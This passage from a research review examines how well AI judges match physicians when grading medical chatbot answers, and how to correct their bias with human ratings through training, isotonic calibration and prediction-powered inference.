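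Collaco and colleagues tested an AI judge on patients' questions. At two Mayo Clinic sites, 112 patients asked a chatbot 1,285 questions about surgery, such as how to prepare or what to expect afterwards. Physicians decided whether each question was within the chatbot's scope and whether the chatbot had responded properly. The judge followed the same steps and could consult the clinical guidance the chatbot had used. It put 93.1% of the exchanges in the same category as the physicians did, with a kappa of 0.85.

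The Mayo Clinic judge had the advantage of instructions that Collaco and colleagues had refined on 132 practice questions before the test. The judge and the chatbot were also the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. That could have made the judge overlook the chatbot's mistakes, but it was slightly stricter than the physicians overall.

### Which criteria judges find difficult

Judges generally come closest to specialists on questions that they can answer by checking the text. They do worse when the answer depends on local knowledge, on values or on how serious a problem is. Even the studies with high overall agreement contain examples:

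| Study | Close agreement | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Whether the AI doctor gave in | The panel never chose "avoided the question", which the physicians chose in 5 and 10 of 95 conversations |
| Bentley and colleagues | Ratings as a whole | The judges missed 16 to 24 of the 106 ratings of "high potential for harm" |
| Collaco and colleagues | Share of exchanges handled properly: 72.2% for the physicians, 71.1% for the judge | Share of out-of-scope questions handled properly: 57.1% for the physicians, 64.6% for the judge |

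Voting caused the gap in the emergency study. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 7.4% of the conversations as avoidance, between the two physicians' figures of 5.3% and 10.5%. GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast never used the label, so they outvoted Gemini every time. Majority voting can therefore discard a correct label when only one judge gives it.

In the suicide-risk study, GPT-4o rarely objected when a chatbot diagnosed users with a mental illness. When rating the chatbot's boundaries, clinicians cited such a diagnosis as a reason for high potential harm in 10% of their ratings, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A diagnosis is easy to see in a transcript, so GPT-4o and the clinicians may have differed on what counts as one or how serious it is.

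How well an AI judge does depends on the rating criteria as well as the subject. Bentley and colleagues' judges did fairly well on suicide risk because the rating form turned a broad idea of safety into specific behaviours. In Rwanda, the judges had to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely an answer was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Vague criteria also make it harder for specialists to agree. Krippendorff's alpha among the Rwandan clinicians was 0.55, even after they had discussed their largest differences.

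Williams and colleagues give a similar explanation for why two large medical benchmarks reported better results. MedHELM has only three criteria: accuracy, completeness and clarity. A single score for completeness cannot show that judges notice missing information but tolerate irrelevant material. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria are much more specific, such as whether the answer states which medicine to take and at what dose. In the Rwandan rubric, that point would be a small part of a broad score for agreement with medical consensus. HealthBench reported that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria examined.

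This explanation is plausible, but Williams and colleagues did not test it. The studies also differed in their judges, prompts, languages and statistical tests. The type of scale cannot be the whole explanation, because MedHELM also used scores from 1 to 5. A direct test would have the same judges and clinicians grade the same Rwandan answers twice, once with the broad criteria and once with specific yes-or-no questions. Better prompts, such as ones that include Rwandan clinical guidelines, might also help.

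### The human-agreement standard

Researchers often consider an AI judge good enough if it agrees with specialists as often as specialists agree with each other. *PATIENTAGENTBENCH* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for an AI jury that grades health assistants. *GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025), a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, makes the same comparison outside medicine. Its automated grader agreed with professionals about 66% of the time, while professionals agreed with each other about 71% of the time.

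The standard seems fair, since it does not demand more of a judge than of a person. But it says nothing about the direction of the disagreements. Suppose that two experts check 100 answers for dangerous advice. Both flag the same ten answers, each flags another ten that the other accepts, and they agree that the remaining 70 are safe. Each expert has flagged 20%, and they agree on 80 of the 100 answers. Now compare three possible judges with them:

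| Evaluator | Answers flagged | Agreement with each expert | Kappa with each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 20% | 80% | 0.38 |
| Judge that flags nothing | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| Judge that flags only what both experts flagged | 10% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Judge that flags whatever either expert flagged | 30% | 90% | 0.74 |

All three judges meet the standard on percentage agreement, including the one that never flags an answer as dangerous. That judge fails on kappa, but the other two still pass. Both agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other, yet one reports half as many dangerous answers as the experts and the other reports 50% more. This can happen because the experts' disagreements run in both directions and cancel out in the average, while each judge's disagreements all run in one direction.

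The same thing happens with numerical scores. Let each expert's score equal the panel's average for that answer plus a random deviation with standard deviation σ. Let the judge's score equal the panel's average plus a constant bias *b* and a random deviation with standard deviation σ_J. If these deviations are independent, the average squared differences are

$$\text{two experts: } 2\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{judge and expert: } b^2 + \sigma_J^2 + \sigma^2$$

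The judge is therefore at least as close to an expert as another expert is whenever

$$b^2 + \sigma_J^2 \le \sigma^2$$

If σ is 0.7 points, a judge with no random error can be 0.7 points too lenient on every answer and still pass. That is more than three times the margin of 0.2 that Williams and colleagues allowed. AI judges are so consistent that they can have a large bias without exceeding the limit.

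Looser measures of agreement make it even easier for an AI judge to pass. Vatanparvar and colleagues report "adjacent" agreement of 79% to 93% between their jury and clinicians on a five-point scale. Adjacent agreement normally means two scores differ by no more than one point. By that definition, a judge that scored every answer one point above the clinicians would have 100% agreement.

In Peng and colleagues' study, for example, the AI panel and one of the physicians agreed on whether the AI doctor had refused appropriately nearly as closely as the two physicians did (kappa of 0.874 versus 0.895). But the physicians found appropriate refusals in 49.5% and 44.2% of the conversations, and the panel found them in 55.8%, overstating the physicians' average by nine percentage points.

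The comparison can also be unfair, because the judge may be measured against the specialists' consensus while the specialists are measured against each other. Bentley and colleagues' GPT-4o judge had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 among individual clinicians. A consensus of three people is less erratic than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76.

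In other studies, the method of comparison gives the specialists an advantage. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges and three physicians rate whether an AI system's advice on 40 real cases agreed with the advice a specialist had originally given. DeepSeek R1, the best of the AI judges, had a kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' majority verdict. The physicians scored between 0.69 and 0.90, but each physician's own vote helped decide the majority. Even if all three had tossed coins, each would have agreed with the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. When raters were compared one to one, kappa was 0.34 to 0.59 between two physicians and 0.55 to 0.65 between DeepSeek R1 and a physician.

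The standard is easier to meet when specialists agree less. Wu and colleagues also asked the three physicians whether they preferred the AI's advice or the specialist's in cases where the AI and the specialist agreed. One physician preferred the AI's in 82% of cases and another in 13%, and kappa among the three was −0.12. A judge that chose at random would have met the standard here, though the preference figures come from very few cases.

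AI models can also meet the standard and still agree with each other far more often than physicians do, so a group of models is not interchangeable with a group of physicians. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, two physicians gave the same answer 55.9% of the time, a model and a physician 57.9%, and two models 76.8%. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but a jury of similar models could likewise appear to reach a consensus on a question that divides physicians.

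A more useful validation would compare the averages, with a margin set in advance, and also count how many of the answers that specialists considered harmful the judge caught. Even then, the result may not hold for a better or worse system. In the Mayo Clinic study, the judge accepted 94.6% of the responses that the physicians considered correct and 9.8% of those they considered incorrect. If a system's true share of correct responses is *p*, and these error rates stay the same, the judge will report

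$$0.946\,p + 0.098\,(1 - p)$$

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out at the chatbot's actual level of 72.2%, which the judge estimates as 71%. The judge would estimate 90% for a system that is right 95% of the time and 44% for one that is right 40% of the time. It would rank these two systems correctly but understate the gap between them by about eight percentage points.

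## Correcting AI judges with a small set of human ratings

The Mayo Clinic judge's error rates are known only because physicians had classified the same exchanges. Researchers can also use such ratings to reduce a judge's errors. They can change the judge, either by training it on specialists' scores or by converting its scores to the specialists' scale, which can make individual grades more accurate. Or they can leave the judge as it is and correct its average score. This doesn't improve individual grades, but it comes with a statistical guarantee if researchers choose the human-rated answers at random.

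### Training a judge on physicians' scores

Buckley and colleagues assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores from seven studies. Eleven physicians scored answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. An AI judge that matches physicians on one of the collection's tasks can fall far short on another (see the previous section).

The judges also disagreed with each other. On diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' average of 74% of the available points, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. Gemini gave lower scores than the physicians did on published case conferences (77% against 88%) and higher scores on consultation notes (91% against 86%). Adding a fixed number of points to Gemini's scores would therefore bring them closer to the physicians' on the case conferences but move them further away on the notes.

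Buckley and colleagues then trained their own judge, PrecepTron, from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model small enough for a hospital to run on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Each training example paired an answer and its rubric with the score physicians had given. The training method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the model's original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added weights to make the model more likely to output the physicians' scores. The team trained PrecepTron on 2 to 46 cases per task and tested it on the rest.

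Most of the answers had high scores, so a model could learn to give high scores to everything. To prevent this, the team repeated the rarer low and middle scores in the training data. Without the repetition, agreement with physicians on consultation notes fell only from 79% to 77%, but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

| Task | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron | Best frontier judge | Between physicians |
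|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences | 82% | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Diagnostic cases | 46% | 61% | 68% (Gemini) | 67% |
| Management cases | 72% | 80% | 84% (Claude) | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 76% | 81% | 82% (Claude) | 77% |
| Emergency cases | 87% | 91% | 91% (Claude) | 88% |

Agreement here means a score within one point on the 0–5 scale used for case conferences and emergency cases, or within 10% of the maximum on the other tasks. Training improved agreement on all five tasks, and PrecepTron reached the physicians' level on three. A jury of the three frontier judges did worse than PrecepTron on two tasks and equally well on the others. The best frontier judge was sometimes better, but which model was best varied by task, and researchers could not have known which one to pick without physicians' scores.

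PrecepTron still fell well short of the physicians on management cases. On emergency cases, its agreement rose after training but its weighted kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60, so it may have become worse at separating good answers from bad ones. The largest gain, 15 points on the diagnostic cases, is the least certain because it was measured on only 185 answers to four cases. The other two cases in that set were used for training.

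Changing the prompt worked less well than training. A program that searches automatically for better prompts lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement on management cases from 72% to 63%. Buckley and colleagues suggest that researchers with a new task start with 50 to 100 physician-scored answers. The set should include weak answers as well as strong ones, because a judge can't learn to recognise weak answers if the set contains almost none.

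They also used PrecepTron to regrade the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. It reproduced the main findings:

- GPT-4 was often right on difficult published cases.
- A chatbot's written reasoning and that of senior physicians came out in the same order as before.
- GPT-4 did as well as or better than physicians with conventional resources on diagnosis, and again in a separate study on management.
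- Diagnostic accuracy in an emergency department rose from triage to admission, with OpenAI's o1 level with internists throughout.

This is good evidence that PrecepTron can imitate a panel on new cases. It is not independent evidence for the findings, because PrecepTron learned from the same panels' scores, including their errors as well as their standards. It also only regraded the answers and did not repeat the randomised trials behind some of the studies.

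One of PrecepTron's mistakes may reflect such an inherited standard. In another experiment, it graded diagnoses that GPT-5 had made from only the first few words of a case. For a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue, GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two disturbances of heart rhythm. The true diagnosis was an abnormal passage between the gullet and the sac around the heart, a complication of earlier treatment for a rhythm disturbance. PrecepTron still gave the top score, which the rubric reserves for lists that contain the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the physicians it learned from may have been lenient.

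### Converting a jury's scores to the panel's scale

A simpler approach converts the model's scores without changing the model. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* for a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases from South African public hospitals and agreed on a diagnosis for each. The panels then scored 330 other diagnoses of these cases, 300 from AI models and 30 from the treating doctors, on four scales from 1 to 5. The jury scored the same diagnoses, using the panel's diagnosis and reasoning for each case as the reference.

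The jury was about a point too strict on every scale, but it put the diagnoses in roughly the right order. Isotonic regression suits this situation. It finds the conversion that brings the judge's scores closest to the panel's, on the sole condition that a higher judge score never converts to a lower result. Suppose that a panel has rated 65 answers that a judge also scored:

| Judge's score | Answers | Panel's average | Converted score |
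|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

For most rows, the converted score is the panel's average. But the panel's average falls from 3.2 to 2.9 as the judge's score rises from 2 to 3, which breaks the condition. The method therefore merges those two rows and converts both scores to the joint average, (20 × 3.2 + 10 × 2.9) / 30 = 3.1. A judge score of 3.5 would convert to 3.6, halfway between 3.1 and 4.1.

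Each converted score is an average of panel scores, so the converted scores have the same overall average as the panel's scores on these 65 answers. However, the conversion cannot separate two answers that the judge scored equally, or correct the order of two answers that the judge ranked wrongly.

Rouillard and colleagues fitted a separate conversion for each model and scale, 12 in all, and averaged the three models' converted scores. They tested each conversion on diagnoses that they had left out when fitting it:

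| Scale | Jury's average shortfall before | Typical error before | Typical error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| List of possible diagnoses on admission | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.14 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Patient safety | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The average shortfall disappeared on all four scales. The typical error for a single score (the root mean squared difference from the panel) also fell, but was still a point or more. Converted scores are therefore much better suited to averages than to decisions about individual patients. The order of the diagnoses and the ranking of the models that made them hardly changed. Kendall's tau with the panels' ranking rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

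A second set of specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses. On most measures, the converted jury scores were closer to the original panels' scores than the second specialists' scores were. This comparison gave the jury an advantage, because the conversion had been fitted to the original panels' scoring and the second specialists' scores had no such adjustment. The jury did not favour diagnoses from the developers of its own models, which is consistent with the earlier observation that judges given the correct diagnosis have less opportunity for self-preference.

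Converting the jury's scores could make it miss more risky diagnoses. Rouillard and colleagues counted a diagnosis as missed when the panel gave it a safety score of 1 or 2 and an evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The jury missed 4.2% of the diagnoses that the panel considered risky, but that figure is based on its strict scores before conversion. Conversion raises safety scores by almost a point on average, which could push more of the risky diagnoses past the three-point threshold. A hospital that uses a jury to find dangerous answers should therefore check the converted scores separately for missed cases.

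### Correcting the average and not the judge

Prediction-powered inference leaves the judge's individual grades as they are. Suppose that a judge grades all *N* answers in an evaluation, and that specialists rate a random subset *L* of *n* answers. Let *J* be the judge's score for an answer and *H* the specialists' rating. The estimate is the judge's average over all the answers plus the average gap between specialists and judge on the subset:

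$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in L}\left(H_i - J_i\right)$$

Suppose the judge averages 4.30 over 10,000 answers. On 500 randomly chosen answers, the judge averages 4.25 and the specialists average 3.80. The specialists' average is 0.45 lower, so the corrected estimate is 4.30 − 0.45 = 3.85.

To see why this works, write $\bar{J}$ for the judge's average over all *N* answers and $\bar{H}$ for the average that the specialists would have given if they had rated all of them. In a random subset, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the expected gap is the gap over all the answers, $\bar{H} - \bar{J}$. The expected value of the estimate is then

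$$\bar{J} + (\bar{H} - \bar{J}) = \bar{H}$$

which is the panel's average. Nothing in this argument requires the judge to be good. If it scores every answer a point too high, its average rises by one point, the gap falls by one point, and the estimate stays the same.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. In the example, the specialists' own average was 3.80, but the judge's scores suggest that the 500 answers happened to be slightly worse than the rest (4.25 against 4.30), and the method corrects for this bad luck. Writing the estimate in this form also allows researchers to give the judge a weight λ:

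$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{H}_L + \lambda\,(\bar{J} - \bar{J}_L)$$

Here the subscript *L* marks averages over the subset. With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge's scores. The term in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ that researchers fix in advance.

If the judge grades far more answers than the specialists do, $\bar{J}$ has almost no random error of its own. The variance of the estimate is then

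$$\frac{\sigma_H^2 - 2\lambda\,\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_J + \lambda^2\sigma_J^2}{n}$$

where σ_H and σ_J are the standard deviations of the two kinds of score and ρ is the correlation between them. This is smallest when λ = ρσ_H/σ_J, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

An estimate from the specialists' ratings alone would have a variance of σ_H²/*n*, so using the judge multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, 500 human ratings combined with the judge give the same precision as 500/0.75, or about 667, human ratings alone. With a correlation of 0.8, they give the same precision as about 1,389.

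The weight λ matters when the judge is poor. If human and judge scores have equal variance and λ is fixed at 1, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that from the human ratings alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. With a correlation of 0.3, this would raise the variance by 40%, whereas the best weight would lower it by 9%. Researchers usually estimate the weight from the human-rated answers, which is unreliable when there are few of them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human ratings for each system compared and advises against the method with fewer than 15.

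Arawjo also shows how the correction can change a conclusion, using constructed data where the true effect is known. A student adds rules to a feedback tool to make its writing plainer, which improves the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25. But the rules also make the feedback shorter, and the AI judge gives longer feedback higher scores, so it rates the new version 0.08 points worse. After the student rates 15 randomly chosen answers from each version, the corrected estimate is that the new version is 1.43 points better, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

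This judge's intraclass correlation with the human ratings was 0.83, which is excellent by the usual standard. But in Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected judge scores were most likely to find a false difference between systems when weighted kappa was about 0.8 to 0.9. This happened because the simulated judges could favour one system, and a consistent judge's favouritism is more likely than a noisy judge's to look like a clear difference in quality.

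### How many human ratings are needed

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* turns the same idea into a method for planning a study. Researchers first calculate how many human ratings they would need without a judge, *n*\*. They then have the judge grade *N* answers and specialists rate a random *n* of them. The paper's estimator predicts the missing human ratings from the judge's scores and corrects the predictions with the ratings that exist. It is valid even if the predictions are poor, because the researchers set each answer's chance of human review themselves and so know it exactly. Solving the paper's variance formula for *n* gives

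$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1-\rho^2}}$$

The table shows the number of human ratings, rounded up, that would replace 200 ratings without a judge:

| Correlation between judge and specialists | Judge grades 400 answers | Judge grades 2,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 172 | 154 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 136 | 108 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 106 | 77 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 42 | 38 |

The last column is *n*\*(1 − ρ²), the minimum number of human ratings needed, no matter how many answers the judge grades. Most of the reduction in human ratings comes from the first AI grades, so using a better judge usually helps more than adding more AI grades.

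Correlations between AI judges and humans are often moderate in practice. The rank correlation between Rouillard and colleagues' jury and the panels was 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the scale. If the ordinary correlation is similar, 500 human ratings combined with the jury's scores would give estimates about as precise as roughly 690 to 930 human ratings alone. Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation (ρ²) of at least 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.63, and not using a judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

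At Rwandan prices, using a judge saves money only if its scores correlate well enough with human ratings. At $9.17 each, 500 human ratings cost $4,585. Suppose a judge grades 5,000 answers at $0.12 each, or $600. With a correlation of 0.8, specialists need to rate only 193 answers for the same precision, and the total cost is about $2,370. With a correlation of 0.5, they need to rate 385, and the total is about $4,130. At 0.3, the total rises to about $4,820, more than the human ratings alone. The correlation may well be that low for the Rwandan questions, where weighted kappa between a judge and a clinician averaged 0.22.

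Researchers can also send more answers for human review where the judge is weak. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives an example with two groups of 500 answers, in which ρ² is 0.8 for one group and 0.3 for the other. To match 200 human ratings, the most efficient design has specialists rate 33 answers from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is small. Across the paper's examples, it is at most 12.9%, when the judge is very good on one group and nearly useless on the other.

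Researchers have to guess the correlation when planning a study, usually from a pilot. Suppose they expect a ρ² of 0.7, have the judge grade 2,000 answers, and collect 65 human ratings to match the precision of 200. If ρ² turns out to be 0.5, those 65 ratings give only the precision of about 126. The corrected average is still unbiased, but its interval is wider than planned. The paper recommends calculating the sample size with a deliberately low value of ρ².

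In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues (2025) study how many human ratings are needed to measure how well a judge agrees with specialists. Estimating a system's quality can require a different number, so a study that does both should plan for the larger number.

None of these formulas accounts for how many specialists supply the ratings. If one physician rates all 65 answers, the method estimates that physician's average rating. An AI judge cannot reduce the uncertainty from a small panel, because it adds graded answers but no specialists.

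### The limit for judges no better than the model

A judge saves the least when it grades a system as good as itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for yes-or-no ratings. Let *b* be the share of a system's answers that are truly acceptable, and let *a* be the share on which the judge's verdict is right. If

$$0.5 \le a \le b$$

then ρ² is at most 0.5. No unbiased method can then make *n* human ratings do the work of more than 2*n*, however many answers the judge grades.

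The theorem assumes that researchers choose the human-rated answers at random and that their method uses only the verdicts, without modelling which questions are hard for the judge. The condition *a* ≤ *b* is reasonable when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, because a judge that is worse at the task than the system will also make more mistakes in grading it. Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit for prediction-powered inference, under a similar condition, when judges give probabilities instead of verdicts.

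The Mayo Clinic judge accepted 94.6% of the correct responses and 9.8% of the incorrect ones, so it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 72% for the chatbot. Because the judge was more accurate than the chatbot, the theorem does not apply. The judge's verdicts correlate with the human ratings strongly enough that each human rating, combined with them, is as informative as 3.3 human ratings alone.

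Now suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, grades a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. Of 1,000 responses, 50 are wrong, and the judge rejects 45 of them. It also rejects 51 correct responses, so most of its rejections are mistakes. The judge is still right about 94% of the time, but that is slightly less often than the chatbot. With the judge's grades, each human rating is worth only 1.6 ratings without them. A judge therefore becomes less useful as the systems it grades improve, unless its error rates fall.

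Without correction, a judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by whether they give the same answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, so it matches the judge on 95 questions, including the 15 that both get wrong. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it matches the judge on 85. The judge ranks A first, although B answers 95 questions correctly and A answers 85.

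Dorner and colleagues checked the limit with older models on two public tests. The possible saving in human ratings stayed below a factor of two, and often far below it, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher for better judges. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the maximum saving is a factor of four. Judges that receive a reference diagnosis or detailed criteria can meet this condition, because checking an answer against a reference is easier than finding the answer.

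### When the guarantee fails

The correction works only if the gap between specialists and judge on the rated answers is representative of the gap on all the answers. It fails if specialists mainly rate answers that somebody has flagged. If a judge is 0.2 points too lenient on ordinary answers and 1.5 points too lenient on the 10% that are dangerous, it is 0.33 points too lenient on average. But if half of the rated answers are dangerous, the judge appears to be 0.85 points too lenient, and the corrected average is 0.52 points too low. Oversampling dangerous answers is fine if researchers know each answer's chance of selection and weight the ratings accordingly.

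If researchers also use the 100 human-rated answers to adjust the judge's prompt until it agrees with the human ratings, the gap between judge and human ratings will be smaller on those answers than on new ones. Arawjo therefore recommends setting aside separate answers for tuning, even if tuning only means reading some disagreements and rewording the instructions.

A gap measured on one AI system may not hold for another. Reversing the previous section's formula for the Mayo Clinic judge turns its reported share of correct responses into an estimate of the true share:

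$$p = \frac{\text{reported share} - 0.098}{0.946 - 0.098}$$

The formula turns the reported 71% into 72%, which is correct. But suppose another chatbot is right 60% of the time and writes so fluently that the judge accepts 30% of its incorrect responses. The judge reports 69%, and the formula turns this into 70%, which is ten points too high.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. One measure of a judge's quality is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident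 conclusion that the better model was worse. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by using human ratings of each model's own answers, but researchers must pay for new ratings whenever they add a model.

Rouillard and colleagues' conversion depends on the mix of cases and the choice of models. They chose 54% of the panel's cases because every AI model tested had scored poorly against the treating doctors' diagnoses, so the panel saw an unusual share of disputed cases. They then applied the conversion to 3,034 further diagnoses. That larger set included ten AI models, and the panels had scored no diagnoses from four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The conversion was stable when they left out parts of the original data, but that test cannot show whether it holds for ordinary cases or for the four new models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues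 (2026) raise the same question about trained judges such as PrecepTron, which may work less well on newer models or unfamiliar questions.

The judge can change when its maker releases a new version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

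According to Zhang and Yang, converting the scores is enough if they have all moved by a similar amount. If the order of the answers has changed, researchers have to rescore the old answers with the new judge, because no conversion can restore the order. If the new judge gives nearly all answers the same score, researchers shouldn't use it. About 200 grades on a fixed set of answers were enough to tell these cases apart.

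Prediction-powered inference makes a new version of the AI judge less of a problem, provided that researchers notice the change. The specialists' ratings of the answers still apply, so researchers can have the new judge regrade everything and measure the gap again without paying for more ratings. If the new judge gives every answer the same score, its best weight is zero and the estimate is the specialists' average. An unannounced change partway through an evaluation is dangerous because researchers would apply the gap measured with the old version to grades from the new one.

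*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a way to detect such changes. Researchers have the judge repeatedly grade a fixed set of answers with human ratings. Because the set does not change, a lasting shift in the grades must come from the judge and not from the system under evaluation.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because the cases have changed, for example when users start asking about a new drug. A fixed set of rated answers cannot reveal this, so specialists have to keep rating a small random sample of current answers.

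## When the reference panel is unrepresentative or mistaken

Training, score conversion and prediction-powered inference all bring an AI judge's results closer to those of its reference panel, which is usually a convenience panel. Researchers checked the AI judges of suicide-risk conversations against six clinicians from one company. *DistressBench* compared 455 possible juries of three models and kept the one that agreed best with three clinicians. The jury's ratings are then used in place of ratings from those three clinicians, who were themselves taken to represent their whole profession.

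Each substitution adds its own error. Let $\bar{J}$ be the judge's average rating of a set of answers, $\bar{P}$ the panel's average for the same answers, and θ the average that the whole target population would give them. Then

$$\bar{J} - \theta = (\bar{J} - \bar{P}) + (\bar{P} - \theta)$$

Suppose a profession would give a system's answers 3.80 out of 5 on average, and the panel rates them 0.30 higher, at 4.10. A judge within 0.05 points of the panel will average between 4.05 and 4.15, so it is up to 0.35 points too high. The validation study would report only the judge's difference from the panel, which is well inside the margin of 0.2 that Williams and colleagues allowed in Rwanda. A hospital that accepts systems the judge rates 4 or higher would accept this one, even though the profession would rate it below 4.

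The two errors can also cancel. A judge that is 0.30 points stricter than this panel averages 3.80, which is correct, but it would fail the validation. If researchers then converted its scores to the panel's scale, the average would become 0.30 too high. They could not detect this error from the judge's and panel's ratings alone.

Having the judge grade 300,000 answers instead of 3,000 changes neither error. It only narrows the interval around the wrong average, as a larger volunteer panel does under Meng's identity. The corrections described so far each deal with one part:

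| Step | Judge minus panel | Panel minus target population |
|---|---|---|
| Grade more answers with the judge | No change | No change |
| Train the judge on the panel's scores, or convert its scores | Usually smaller | No change |
| Prediction-powered inference | Removed from the average | No change |
| Weight the panel by specialty, region or workplace | Needs measuring again | Smaller if members are typical of their groups |
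| Have a randomly drawn second panel rate the same answers | No change | Measured |

Researchers can combine these steps, for example by weighting the specialists' ratings first and then correcting the judge's average towards the weighted result.

If the three clinicians behind *DistressBench* have unusual standards, choosing the jury that agrees with them most closely from 455 candidates will favour one that shares those standards. The chosen jury's kappa with the individual clinicians averaged 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. The researchers warn that this higher agreement does not make the jury more expert than the clinicians, since a majority of three verdicts is naturally less erratic than one person's.

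### A second panel for the same answers

To measure how far a panel is from its profession, researchers need ratings of the same answers from people they recruited differently. Suppose they draw 30 specialists at random from a register and each rates 20 answers, while the original panel has also given 600 ratings of those answers. With the standard deviations from the earlier costing example (0.4 between evaluators and 0.7 for the residual), the 95% interval for the original panel's bias is

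$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{30} + \frac{0.7^2}{600} + \frac{0.7^2}{600}} \approx \pm 0.16$$

A bias of 0.30 would show up clearly, but with only six people in the second panel, the interval would be ±0.33 and the same bias could easily be mistaken for chance.

The second panel can be small, so researchers can recruit it carefully. Marcus and colleagues got a 36% response with a letter and a $2 bill. At that rate, recruiting 30 specialists would take about 84 letters, although rating 20 answers is a bigger request than an 11-minute questionnaire. A second group of volunteers found through the same contacts would be much less useful, because it might share the first group's bias and agree with it for that reason.

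The choice of panel can decide whether a judge looks excellent or useless. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries in which 16 systems each summarised 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The largest AI judge tested, an older open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, had these correlations with the two panels:

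| Quality rated | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. A better judge would not have helped either, because the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 as model size increased, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05.

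Narayanan also calculated how much of the variation in each panel's ratings depended on which system had written the summary. The figure was 18% to 34% for the experts but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article, so they were useless for ranking the systems, however consistent they were. Researchers can run this check on a single panel. A panel that passes can distinguish between systems but could still favour the wrong ones.

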